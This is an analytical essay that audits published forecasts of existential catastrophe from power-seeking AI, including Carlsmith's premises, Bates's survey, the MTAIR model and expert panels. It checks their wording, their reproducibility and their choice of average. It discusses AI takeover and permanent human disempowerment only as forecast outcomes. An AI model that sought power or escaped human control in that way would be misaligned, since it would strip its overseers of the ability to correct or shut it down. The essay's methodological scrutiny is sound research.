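Forecasters can check the product of the premises' probabilities against a direct estimate of the final outcome. According to Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters about his premises and, separately, about the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI.

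### What the numerical definitions gain and lose

The tournament and the panel avoid most of this trouble because their outcomes are counts of people, but a takeover without mass death would not count. That may be acceptable to an agency whose job is to prevent deaths, but it would leave out part of what worries Carlsmith.

The phrase "caused by AI" is harder to apply than the death toll. Tournament participants whose arguments Hadshar collects mention bioweapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains as ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Each of these could also appear in a forecast about some other risk. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some forecasters on the panel argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that one without AI is hard to imagine, while others treated the non-AI routes as substantial risks in their own right. The median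 expert attributes two-thirds of the risk to AI under rapid progress, but that figure depends partly on which catastrophes each expert counts as caused by AI.

The panel's question about catastrophes from any cause also leaves unclear whether ordinary deaths count towards the 10%. Around 60 million people die every year, which over five years comes to between 3% and 4% of the people alive at the start. If those deaths count, a disaster would have to kill only another 6% or 7%. The institute does not address this in its summary. The effect on the median is probably slight, because few forecasters are likely to have done the arithmetic. Adding the word "additional" before "deaths" would remove the ambiguity.

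### How mismatched questions spoil comparisons

In the contest that Bates entered, for example, the Future Fund gave a 15% chance that, if someone develops AGI by 2070, losing control of it would lead to human extinction or drastically reduce what humanity could achieve. That is three times Carlsmith's 5%, but Bates identified three differences between the questions.

- **Date.** Carlsmith's catastrophe has to happen by 2070. In the Future Fund's question, 2070 is the deadline for AGI, and the catastrophe can come at any time afterwards.
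- **Conditioning.** Carlsmith's 5% allows for a 35% chance that nobody can build the relevant systems in time. Without that premise his product rises from 5.1% to 7.9%.
- **Cause.** The Future Fund treats misuse of AI as a separate problem from loss of control. Carlsmith also leaves misuse out, despite Bates's reading, so this difference is probably not real.

No formula converts one question into the other, so Bates ran a new survey. It still did not match the Future Fund's question exactly, because Bates did not tell respondents to assume AGI by 2070. Seven of the 42 expected AGI after 2070. Bates found no significant difference between their answers and the others', and kept all seven in the sample.

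As a rough check, Bates also treated the invention of AGI as certain and multiplied the odds on the other premises by 1.5. A probability of 40%, for example, is odds of 2 to 3, which become 3 to 3, or 50%. With Carlsmith's own numbers, this gives 15.2%, almost exactly the Future Fund's figure. Bates says that the step has no methodological justification, and a different multiplier would have given a different answer, so the match doesn't show that the two estimates agree.

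The Future Fund's definition of AGI creates another difficulty. AGI means, roughly, AI that can do any job a person can do for $25 an hour or less, or that transforms the world to a comparable degree. AI that causes extinction or drastically limits humanity's future counts automatically, so the assumption that AGI arrives partly includes the outcome being estimated. Suppose there is a 60% chance of AGI in the ordinary sense by 2070, a 15% risk of catastrophe if it arrives, and a further 2% chance that some lesser AI causes a catastrophe instead. Under the Future Fund's definition, the risk given AGI is (9 + 2) ÷ (60 + 2), or about 18%, because a lesser AI that causes a catastrophe counts as AGI.

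Hadshar's comparison of published estimates has similar problems. It lists about 14% for Carlsmith beside the tournament's forecasts of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. The 14% is the product of his first four premises' probabilities, which gives the chance of $1 trillion of damage. Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion, so an event could far exceed his threshold without killing anywhere near 10% of humanity. Hadshar does warn that other forecasts may use different definitions, and explains the 14% in a footnote.

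There is a less obvious mismatch in one of Hadshar's main findings. Hadshar reports that superforecasters more than quadruple their forecast of AI extinction by 2100, from 0.225% to 1%, if they assume AGI by 2070. The 0.225% is for extinction caused by AI, but the 1% comes from a follow-up survey that, in the wording Hadshar quotes, asked for "the probability of human extinction" without naming a cause. The superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes was already 1%. Many respondents may have assumed the question meant extinction caused by AI, but the change of question could account for much of the increase.

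### Moving an estimate to another date

Readers often want to compare a figure for 2070 with one for 2100. The usual method is to assume a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of catastrophe in every year that begins without one. From the start of 2021 to the end of 2070 is 50 years, so for Carlsmith's 5%

(1 − h)^50 = 0.95, which gives h = 0.10% a year.

To the end of 2100 is 80 years, and the chance of getting through all of them is 0.95^(80/50) = 0.921. The risk by 2100 is therefore 7.9%. (Carlsmith's product without premise 1 is also 7.9%. This is a coincidence, and neither figure supports the other.)

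Carlsmith's argument doesn't support a constant hazard. His catastrophe requires systems that did not exist in 2021, so the yearly risk must start near zero. It might peak soon after such systems arrive and then fall as people learn to control them. The figure for 2100 might then be barely above 5%. If systems from the 2060s took decades to gain power, the 2100 figure could be well above 7.9%. Carlsmith notes that a later date would raise his number, but does not say by how much.

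The forecast aggregates allow a rough test, because they give medians for several dates.

| Forecast | Starting figure | Constant hazard implies for 2100 | Actual median for 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament AI experts, extinction | 1.1% by 2050 | 3.0% | 3% |
| Tournament AI experts, extinction | 0.02% by 2030 | 0.2% | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, extinction | 0.03% by 2050 | 0.08% | 0.38% |
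| Panel experts, catastrophe under rapid progress | 1% by 2030 | About 15% | 10% |

The method works almost perfectly in the first row. In the second row, its figure for the same group is too low by a factor of 15, and in the last row its figure is too high. Without the later medians, nobody could have told which case applied. An author who wants to give readers a figure for 2100 should therefore estimate it directly.

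### The value judgement in "existential catastrophe"

Carlsmith loosely follows the philosopher Toby Ord in treating an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures that human civilisation could realistically have. Ord deliberately left open how to measure this value, and Carlsmith explains why measuring it is difficult. If the measure is the best future still open to us, a permanent tyranny might not count as a catastrophe, because the tyrants could in principle choose to create a wonderful world. If it is the expected value of the future, learning that the universe is smaller than we thought could count as one, though it harmed nobody. Carlsmith doesn't solve the problem and invites readers to use their own definitions, so readers who accept his 5% may be accepting different claims.

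Better wording could deal with the tyrants and the shrinking universe, but people would still have to judge which futures are good. Someone who expects AI systems to build an excellent civilisation could accept that humans have permanently lost power and still deny that this is a catastrophe. The tournament's 10% threshold also reflects a judgement about what matters, but the question writers made that judgement in advance, and nobody has to make it again to decide whether the event has happened.

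However, the judgement doesn't have to be part of the endpoint. Carlsmith confines most of it to premise 6, where he gives a 95% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. His probabilities for the first five premises multiply to a 5.4% chance of the disempowerment itself. A reader who would give premise 6 only 50% can multiply the 5.4% by that instead and get 2.7%. The right mark is therefore "not met but achievable" rather than "cannot be met".

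Disempowerment would still need an observable test, because nobody in 2070 could confirm that a loss of power was permanent. One possible wording is "On 31 December 2070, AI systems that no human organisation can overrule or shut down control most of the world's electricity, computing power and weapons, and have done so for five years." People could argue over whether AI systems had "control", but they would mostly be arguing about facts. The five-year condition would exclude a takeover in 2068, which is the kind of loss Carlsmith warns about. An author could give a separate probability for the scenarios that this wording leaves out.

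| Estimate | Mark for the endpoint | What would earn or strengthen a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Not met but achievable | Report disempowerment separately, with an observable test |
| Bates | Not met but achievable | Add the same test and a deadline, and tell respondents whether to assume that no other catastrophe comes first |
| MTAIR model | Not met but achievable | Add the same test, and make users enter a year that appears beside every result |
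| Tournament | Met | Draw a boundary between AI and other causes that forecasters apply in the same way |
| Panel, Wave 9 | Met | Draw the same boundary, and state whether ordinary deaths count |

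## Can an outsider reproduce the number?

Condition 2 ends by requiring that an outsider be able to reproduce the results independently. In the village with polluted wells, the outsider could redo the arithmetic with the published figures, or rerun the simulation from the original measurements. They could also go to the village and take new measurements of the wells and everyone's weight. EPA asks only for "the results of the analysis" to be reproducible, so the condition probably doesn't require new measurements. However, only new measurements would show whether the original ones were typical.

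An auditor of an AI estimate can repeat the arithmetic, rerun the calculation from the individual answers, or ask other people the same questions. The estimate passes the last of these checks if its file contains the questions and the procedure, even if new respondents give quite different answers.

In principle 11, EPA asks for the formulas, a definition of every term, the version of any outside model, and the main strengths and limits of the method.

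### Repeating the arithmetic

Carlsmith's original estimate passes at once:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.0514

His appendix allows a check from the other direction. There he restates the argument as a series of ways to avoid catastrophe, with probabilities of 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%. Each one counts only if the world has got that far down the chain, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is

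0.35 + (0.65 × 0.20) + (0.52 × 0.60) + (0.208 × 0.35) + (0.135 × 0.60) + (0.054 × 0.05) = 0.949

This leaves 5.1%, as it should. The match shows that Carlsmith's numbers are consistent, though not that they are right.

An outsider can't reproduce Carlsmith's later figure of more than 10% either. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates reports looking for the revised premise values and not finding them. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith compares other people's answers with his own premise by premise, but he uses his 2021 values. He therefore appears never to have published the revised ones. The new figure is also only a lower limit, so 11% and 60% would both satisfy it.

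The range of about 1% to 40% has a similar gap, because Carlsmith does not list the low and high values he tried. Setting all six premises to 46% would give 1%, and setting them all to 86% would give 40%, but many other combinations would give the same results. He also mentions a rough model in Guesstimate, an online tool that draws random values from ranges, but does not list the ranges he used. Both remarks are in footnotes near the end of the report, which is a poor place for such a wide range because, under condition 2, important assumptions should be easy to find.

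Bates's six averages multiply to the published 18.7%. The averages for the 14 self-described experts in the survey were 95.1%, 75.6%, 69.3%, 85.9%, 75.9% and 91.1%, which multiply to 29.6%, also as published. An outsider can't reproduce Bates's headline figure of 1.6% from the averages, because it is a geometric mean of simulated results and calculating it requires the individual answers.

### Rerunning the calculation from the answers

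Bates offers the whole model as an Excel workbook and invites readers to check it cell by cell. He also promises a link to the full survey answers once they are anonymised, but the version of the essay entered in the contest does not have one. The omission may matter little, because the workbook has to contain the answers in some form to sample from them.

An outsider who had the answers could check the 1.6% without a simulation. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so over a very large number of runs the geometric mean of the results approaches the product of the six questions' geometric means. Six short calculations would therefore replace the 5,000 random draws and avoid a small approximation that Bates made because the computer could not take a 5,000th root.

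The outsider would need to clean the data in the same way, and Bates documents this well. About a third of respondents typed "50%" where the form asked for "50", and a validation question at the end caught these errors. Bates also changed answers of 0% to 1% and answers of 100% to 99%, so someone who wrote 99.9% oddly counts as more certain than someone who wrote 100%.

The rule for replacing answers of 0% can affect the result. Suppose one of the 42 respondents had answered 0% to one question, and an outsider replaced it with 0.1% instead of 1%. The geometric mean for that question would fall by a factor of 10^(1/42), or about 5%, and the headline figure would drop from 1.6% to 1.5%. With several zeros the gap would grow, and without the published rule the outsider would not know why the figures differed.

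Bates does not give a random seed, although EPA tells analysts to always record one. Excel's ordinary random-number functions do not accept a seed, so each rerun of the workbook will give slightly different results. With 5,000 runs, the share of results below 3% should move by only a percentage point or so, so an outsider could still recognise the published result.

The MTAIR model is easier to inspect than a workbook. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* names the software, Analytica, describes the method and links to a copy of the model that runs in a browser. The model has roughly 150 objects. Analytica's free edition only lets people build models with up to 101, but they can still use it to open this one, run it and change its inputs.

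The team's article gives neither a random seed nor a full record of the settings behind each result. The team reports in one passage that about a tenth of the output distribution lies above 17%, and in another that a tenth lies above 15%, apparently with the same settings. The difference could come from random draws, from reading values off a graph, or from a changed setting. Without the seed and settings, an outsider who got 16% could not tell whether they had reproduced the result.

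Rerunning the calculation for a forecast aggregate means sorting the answers and finding the middle one. The Forecasting Research Institute lists a public repository, xpt-lib, which it says holds the anonymised data and code needed to replicate the tournament's results. An outsider could probably also use it to count whether 80 or 89 superforecasters took part. But the institute's summary of the panel's Wave 9 reports medians, which nobody can recompute without the individual answers.

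Bates's workbook is on Dropbox, the MTAIR model is on a server run by Analytica's makers, and the tournament data is on GitHub. The owners can move, change or delete these files, so an auditor should test the links on the day of the audit and keep a dated copy of each.

### Asking other people

Carlsmith's premises have received an unusually thorough review. Twelve invited reviewers answered the same questions he did, and a group of superforecasters did so in 2023. Nine of the reviewers gave a number for every premise. For each of these nine, the table shows the answers in per cent, their product, and the total the reviewer stated.

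| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5.1 | 5 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 44 | 65 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 11 | 12 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 | 30 |
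| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9.0 | 9 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Anonymous reviewer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2.3 | 2 |
| Median of these nine reviewers | 65 | 80 | 65 | 63 | 50 | 90 | 9.6 | 3.5 |
| Superforecasters' median, May 2023 | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 0.2 | 1 |

The other three reviewers' answers did not fit the format. Soares gave 85% for premise 1, 95% for something like premise 3, and 95% for everything after that, which multiply to about 77%. Wallace left out premise 6 and arrived at 2%. A second anonymous reviewer left out premise 3 and put the total below 0.001%.

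The twelve stated totals run from 0.00002% to more than 77%, a factor of nearly four million. Without the two lowest totals, the highest is still about 190 times the lowest remaining one. On premise 3, the difficulty of building systems that do not seek power, the answers range from 0.1% to 95%. Anyone who repeats the elicitation with a dozen new people should therefore expect a different number, possibly a very different one.

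Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, but the stated total is 65%. Reviewers were free to state a total that differed from the product. Kokotajlo worried that long chains of premises produce misleadingly low answers, which may explain the gap. An outsider who only multiplied the answers might wrongly record an arithmetic error.

The table also gives reason to doubt the MTAIR model's headline figure. The MTAIR team describes 9.15% as the median among the reviewers, but the median of the nine products is 3.5%, and the median of all twelve stated totals is 2.75%. Taking the nine reviewers' median answer to each premise and multiplying those medians gives 9.6%. The model has an option called "Median of all reviewers", so the 9.15% is probably a product of medians, and the remaining difference probably comes from how the model treats incomplete answers. If so, a reader who takes 9.15% as the middle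 reviewer's estimate overstates that estimate by a factor of about three.

Multiplying the median answers to each premise can give a figure far too low or far too high to summarize forecasters' overall estimates. Suppose three forecasters answer two premises with 90% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 10% and 10%. Their totals are 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median total is 9%. But the median answer to each premise is 10%, and these multiply to 1%. If the last forecaster had answered 90% to both, the median total would still be 9%, but the medians would multiply to 81%.

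The superforecasters' figures differ in the other direction, since their medians for the individual premises multiply to 0.2%, but their median for all six being true was 1%. In *Superforecasting the premises*, Carlsmith gives both figures and uses the 1% as the headline. He explains them in a footnote, in enough detail for an outsider to see where each number comes from.

The estimates for individual premises show where the superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith. They were more worried about the first three premises, whose probabilities multiply to 42% for them and 21% for him, and far less worried about the last three, which multiply to 0.5% for them and 25% for him. The totals alone, 1% and 5%, would suggest mild disagreement on every premise.

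When the same project asked about AGI directly, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. The product is 2.4%, which is compatible with the 1% because it allows 130 more years for the catastrophe. Their 40% for AGI is harder to reconcile with their 80% for APS systems by the same date. Carlsmith points out that the definitions differ, but leaves open whether they differ enough to justify the gap.

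An outsider can't fully reproduce the superforecasters' medians from the public spreadsheet. The spreadsheet contains the forecasts people made alone at the start, but the headline medians come from the final round in May 2023, when everyone could update their forecasts. By then, the forecasters had moved to a shared platform where they could challenge each other, and other superforecasters had joined.

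Carlsmith also describes some edits to the spreadsheet. One superforecaster had given two sets of answers, based on two definitions of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged them. The original data listed another superforecaster's answer to several questions as 0.01%. Carlsmith replaced these answers after reading that person's written review, in one case with "no answer". These edits seem reasonable, and because he lists them, anyone who disagrees can undo them.

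Repeating this kind of work is expensive. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for the superforecasters' review and the additional questions about AGI. Bates's survey probably took little more than the author's time, but it reached only volunteers. An auditor can't reasonably demand a new elicitation for every estimate, which is another reason to judge the file by whether it contains enough information for someone to run one.

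Even the same person may give a different number when asked again. Carlsmith admits that his central estimate moves between about 1% and 10% with his mood. Small changes of mind can shift the total this much because his six probabilities are multiplied together. Lowering each by a quarter takes the total from 5.1% to 0.9%. Nobody has published repeated answers from the reviewers, so we cannot tell how much more or less they would have disagreed if Open Philanthropy had asked on a different day.

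### How a reader corrected the expert panel

Recalculating a number won't reveal that it came from a different question than the one in the report. This happened with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in late 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute published results from the panel's first three waves. The institute reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress.

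A reader who checked the question found that the 23% was a forecast of a vote share, not a probability that the scenario would occur. The institute had asked the experts to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, in December 2030, as the closest match to reality.

The share of votes an expert expects "rapid" to get can be very different from the probability they give to it winning. One expert might expect a muddled 2030 in which 23% of the panel votes for "rapid" whatever happens, and give it almost no chance of winning. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone votes for "rapid", and otherwise expect no votes for it. Both could answer 23%, so no calculation can recover their probabilities from that answer.

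The reader had first raised a smaller problem, that the institute should have said "best matches reality" instead of treating each scenario as something that either happens or doesn't. The institute agreed to fix that. After a second critic, the blogger titotal, raised the vote-share problem with the institute, it revised the report so that the sentence matched the question.

Wave 9 makes this correction more important, because its estimates of catastrophe are conditional on similar scenarios. A reader who wanted a single overall risk might easily have mistaken the 23%, which is a share of votes, for the probability of rapid progress and multiplied it by the 10% risk in that scenario.

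Rerunning the original data would have produced 23% again. The reader found the error because the institute had published the exact wording of the question, and it could correct the report without asking the experts anything new.

### Marks and the contents of a complete file

| Estimate | Repeating the arithmetic | Rerunning from the answers | Asking other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Met for 5%; not met but achievable for "above 10%" and for the 1% to 40% range | Same as the arithmetic, since there is one set of answers | Met |
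| Bates | Met for 18.7% | Met if the workbook still opens; seed not met but achievable | Met for the questions; not met but achievable for how respondents were recruited |
| MTAIR model | Not met but achievable, because the 9.15% needs an accurate description | Met for the model and inputs if the link still works; seed and settings not met but achievable | Met |
| Tournament | Same as rerunning, since nothing is multiplied | Met, going by the institute's description of the repository | Met |
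| Panel, Wave 9 | Same as rerunning | Not met but achievable | Met |

Condition 2 also requires a discussion of how well the data represent the population. Carlsmith warns that he and the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it. Bates concedes that the 1.6% reflects the beliefs of a community interested in AI and is only as good as that community's judgement. Both admissions are short, but they are the kind of discussion EPA asks for.

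None of the gaps in the table needs new science. A complete file for any of the five estimates would hold:

- the exact wording of every question, with definitions, anything respondents had to assume, and the date on which they answered;
- every individual answer under a code name, including refusals and answers such as "below 1%", with a separate copy for each round of updating;
- the rules for cleaning the data, and a list of each value that someone changed by hand;
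- the formula for every published figure, including whether it is a median of totals or a product of medians;
- the code, workbook or model, with the software version, the number of random draws, the seed and the settings;
- the invitation, where it went, and how many people declined or dropped out;
- a log of later changes, so that a new headline figure comes with its new inputs;
- a dated copy in an archive that the authors can't alter.

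An outsider can recalculate the result from answers listed under code names, so confidentiality is rarely a reason to withhold the numbers. Written comments are riskier to publish because, in a group of 30 well-known experts, a distinctive argument may identify its author. The institute or researcher may therefore have to publish the answers without the reasons behind them.

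## Input distributions and the choice of average

Multiplying the average answers in Bates's survey gives an 18.7% risk of catastrophe, but Bates's headline figure is 1.6%. Both figures come from the same 42 people, so the nearly twelvefold gap must come from how Bates combined their answers. An auditor following the EPA policy should notice the gap under condition 5, which covers how assessors show and justify their distributions, and condition 7, which covers the comparison with a point estimate.

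### Uncertainty about a probability

In the village with polluted wells, the distribution for body weight covers values that anyone could check with a scale. A distribution over a probability is harder to interpret because the probability can't be measured that way. Carlsmith gave 40% to his third premise, on the difficulty of building systems that do not seek power. One person might hold that 40% firmly. Another might think the right figure is either 10% or 70%, with even odds, depending on an unsettled technical question. Both should accept the same bets today, since 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 70% = 40%. If someone answered the question, the second person would change their estimate by 30 percentage points, while the first might not change theirs at all.

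*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* calls this spread "meta-uncertainty" and similarly interprets it as a sign of how far new information would change someone's beliefs. To make a decision, the person can reduce the spread to its mean.

The most direct way to get such a distribution would be to ask people for it. Bates deliberately gave respondents no way to enter a range, although some explained that their views had two peaks and that a single number misrepresented them. The two premise models that use distributions instead substitute disagreement between people for each person's own uncertainty. This can badly understate the uncertainty. If all 42 respondents had answered 50% because they had no idea, the simulation would have treated that premise's probability as known exactly.

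### Drawing answers or fitting a curve

EPA accepts both Bates's technique, which draws individual answers at random, and the MTAIR model's, which draws from a fitted curve. It reports no consensus on which is generally better. Drawing from the answers requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it can only produce values that someone gave. A fitted curve fills the gaps between answers, but it may smooth away real information or add features that were not there.

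The MTAIR curve is a logit-normal distribution. The model converts each reviewer's probability p to log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which is 0 for 50%, 2.2 for 90% and −2.2 for 10%. On that scale, it draws a bell curve centred on the reviewers' median, with the same variance as their answers. It then converts the curve back to probabilities, which keeps every value between 0% and 100%.

In the estimates for Premise 5, that the problem grows until nearly everyone has lost power, one reviewer's answer has a large effect on the fitted curve. The nine reviewers who gave a number for every premise put this one between 0.5% and 95%, with a median of 50%. Their log-odds have a standard deviation of 2.4, so a curve fitted to them has 5% of its weight below 1.9% and 5% above 98.1%. Removing the reviewer who answered 0.5% reduces the standard deviation to 1.5 and, if the median stays at 50%, raises the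 1.9% limit to about 8%.

The wide version also has an odd shape: it peaks near 0.3% and 99.7% and dips in the middle, even though five of the nine reviewers answered between 20% and 64%. The MTAIR team explains how it fitted the curve, but justifies the choice only by saying that the method resembles Bates's. Condition 5 requires a fuller justification. Rerunning the model with the reviewers' actual answers would show whether the curve's shape affects the result.

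### How uncertainty lowers the median

A small example can separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of choosing an average. Suppose a catastrophe requires six premises, and the probability of each is independently 0.3 or 0.9, with equal chance. The average for each premise is 0.6, so the point estimate is 0.6^6, or about 4.7%. Each run of a simulation can give one of seven results, depending on how many of the premises are assigned 0.9.

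| Premises at 0.9 | Risk of catastrophe | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 0.22% | 9.4% |
| 2 | 0.66% | 23.4% |
| 3 | 1.97% | 31.3% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 23.4% |
| 5 | 17.7% | 9.4% |
| 6 | 53.1% | 1.6% |

The median and geometric mean of the results are both 2.0%. The mean is 4.7%, the same as the point estimate. More than half of that mean comes from the bottom two rows, which make up only 11% of the runs.

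The probability of catastrophe is the mean, 4.7%. Imagine 6,400 planets that face the risks in the table in the proportions shown. We should expect about 299 of them to suffer a catastrophe, so if we live on one of the 6,400 and don't know which, our risk is 299 in 6,400. Someone who relied on the median would expect only 126 catastrophes, and an insurer who set premiums that way would charge too little to cover its claims and go bankrupt.

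This is essentially the MTAIR team's reply to Bates. The team uses a standard identity for two uncertain quantities x and y, in which E means the average and cov, the covariance, measures how far they rise and fall together:

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

If x and y are independent, the covariance is zero, and the average of the product is the product of the averages. Repeating the step for each further premise gives the same result for six. Extra uncertainty therefore spreads the results out and lowers the median, while the mean stays where it was. (Linked premises would change the mean as well.)

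The team demonstrates this by starting from Carlsmith's numbers and gradually adding uncertainty to each premise. The median falls from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean barely moves. The mean declines slightly because the team holds each premise's median fixed as its distribution widens. This decline isn't always negligible. With a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale for all six premises, it would reduce Carlsmith's 5.1% to about 4.1%. Holding each premise's mean fixed instead would remove the decline.

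Bates's results also show that 1.6% cannot be the mean, because about 5% of the runs gave a risk of 50% or more, and these alone add at least 0.05 × 50% = 2.5 percentage points to it. Bates says that a simple average of the risks would be "perhaps around 15%". With independent draws from the survey, it should be close to 18.7%, because 5,000 runs leave a standard error of no more than about half a percentage point. Changing answers of 100% to 99% could explain roughly one more point of the gap. The 15% may be a loose description, but an auditor should check the workbook for the cause of the remaining difference.

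EPA warns that a large difference between a point estimate and a Monte Carlo result usually means a fundamental change in the data or methods, and tells assessors to draw attention to it. Here the change is from a mean to a geometric mean. Bates reports both figures but attributes the drop to accounting properly for uncertainty.

Using the median or geometric mean also favours whichever outcome requires fewer conditions to be met. Suppose that six things must all go right to avoid catastrophe, and that the probability of each is again equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9. The mean chance of survival is 4.7%, so the mean risk is 95.3%, while the median risk is 98.0%. By the reasoning in Bates's essay, we would conclude from this uncertainty that we probably live in a very dangerous world.

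Some researchers do think survival has this structure. The MTAIR team cites Nate Soares, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, who lists several things he believes must all go right. His claim about the world differs from Carlsmith's, and only evidence about AI can decide between them. Bates concedes that the essay's result holds only under quite specific assumptions about structure.

When data are limited, EPA tells assessors to choose the widest family of distributions consistent with what they know. In a pollution assessment this is usually the cautious choice, because a wider distribution tends to raise the 95th percentile that regulators look at. But when an author multiplies probabilities and reports the median, following this advice too literally can make the headline estimate more reassuring just because the author is more uncertain.

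### Why the method works for the Fermi paradox

Bates took the method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), where it is sound. The paradox is that our galaxy has so many stars that we might expect signs of other civilisations, yet we see none. Researchers often approach it through the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate of star formation to the lifetime of a civilisation. The product, N, is the expected number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy.

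Sandberg and colleagues begin with a toy case in which nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life arising at any one star. Each factor could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion per star, or 100 expected civilisations among 100 billion stars. The chance of an empty galaxy would then be 3.7 × 10^−44. When a computer draws the nine factors at random instead, the galaxy is empty 21.45% of the time.

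The average number of civilisations in the simulation is still 100, as it must be under the MTAIR team's identity, but the chance of having none changes. For a given N, that chance is roughly e^(−N), which is close to 1 when N is tiny and practically zero once N reaches 100. Runs with very large N keep the average up, but they can't offset the runs where N is tiny, because an empty galaxy is hardly less likely when N is a million than when it is 100.

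The same thing happens with estimates from the scientific literature. Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly picked one published value for each factor and multiplied them, the procedure Bates copied. The resulting values of N had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, yet 30% were below 1. Someone can therefore expect millions of civilisations on average and still think there is nearly a one in three chance that we are alone.

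Bates quotes an illustration by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God tosses a coin and makes 10 billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is 5 billion, but nobody should be surprised to find none. If a similar coin toss made AI catastrophe certain on heads and impossible on tails, the probability of catastrophe would be 50%. This is the arithmetic mean of 100% and 0%, while their geometric mean is zero.

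In the MTAIR team's terms, the Fermi question is how much of the distribution lies below a certain value, and adding uncertainty changes that share. The probability of a single catastrophe, however, is the mean of the distribution.

### What survives of Bates's argument

Uncertainty can lower the risk if there are many chances for the catastrophe to happen. Suppose there will be 100 AI systems, and each independently has a 1% chance of causing one. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^100 = 63%. Now suppose we don't know how hard the technical problem is, and the chance is equally likely to be 0% for every system or 2% for every system. The average per system is still 1%, but the overall risk is half of 1 − 0.98^100, or 43%. The risk is lower because the failures are concentrated in the case where the problem is hard, and failures after the first don't add to the chance of at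 least one catastrophe.

Bates acknowledges that the essay's model assumes only one AGI is ever invented. A model with many AGIs might support a version of the argument that resembles the Fermi case, but its final figure would still be a mean.

Bates's advice to funders is also better supported than the headline. In the toy case with six premises, learning every premise's true value would leave the risk at 2% or less about two times in three, and raise it above 50% once in 64. A funder would want to know which of these is true before spending heavily, and Bates recommends more research into whether we live in a low-risk or high-risk world. Bates also doesn't want readers to over-emphasise the 1.6%, and prefers to present the result as a better than even chance that the risk is below 3%. This is at least a correct use of the simulation, provided that disagreement among 42 people is a reasonable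 guide to what research might reveal.

### Choosing an average for forecasts

The Persuasion Tournament's organisers had no premises to multiply, but they still had to choose an average, and they chose the median. The choice matters because the forecasts span many orders of magnitude. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, converted 163 tournament forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 to yearly risks. The highest was about 250 billion times the lowest nonzero one.

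One of the averages he calculated is the geometric mean of odds. An analyst converts each probability to odds, takes the geometric mean, and converts the result back to a probability. This avoids a problem with the geometric mean of probabilities, which can give chances of catastrophe and of no catastrophe that do not add up to 100%. In the toy case, they would be 2.0% and 94.9%.

| Average | Yearly risk of AI extinction | Same yearly risk over 78 years |
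|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.120% | 8.9% |
| Median | 0.0129% | 1.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.00548% | 0.43% |

The last column is converted from Grilo's figures, and its first entry is higher than the mean of the original forecasts would be. Suppose two forecasters put the risk by 2100 at 0% and 92%. Their mean is 46%, but converting both to yearly risks, averaging those and converting back gives about 71%. So even the decision to work in yearly risks can affect the answer.

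If an agency multiplied the yearly risk by the number of deaths, it would value a safety measure about 22 times as highly using the mean as using the geometric mean of odds. Grilo points out that the choice of forecaster matters far more, since the forecast at the 95th percentile is 489,000 times the one at the 5th. But an organisation that publishes one headline figure has to choose an average, and readers will probably remember only that figure.

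The argument for using the mean in the premise models doesn't automatically apply to a set of forecasts. That argument requires a distribution that already expresses our own beliefs, whereas forecasts are evidence from which to form beliefs. The right average depends on why the forecasters disagree.

Two forecasters might answer 9.2% and 0.1%. If one of them understands AI and the other doesn't, and we can't tell which, we should give each a half chance of being right and use the mean, 4.6%. But they may instead have seen the same evidence for a risk of 1%, with one overstating the odds tenfold and the other understating them tenfold. In that case, the geometric mean of odds cancels the errors and recovers the 1%. Both explanations are probably partly true of the tournament.

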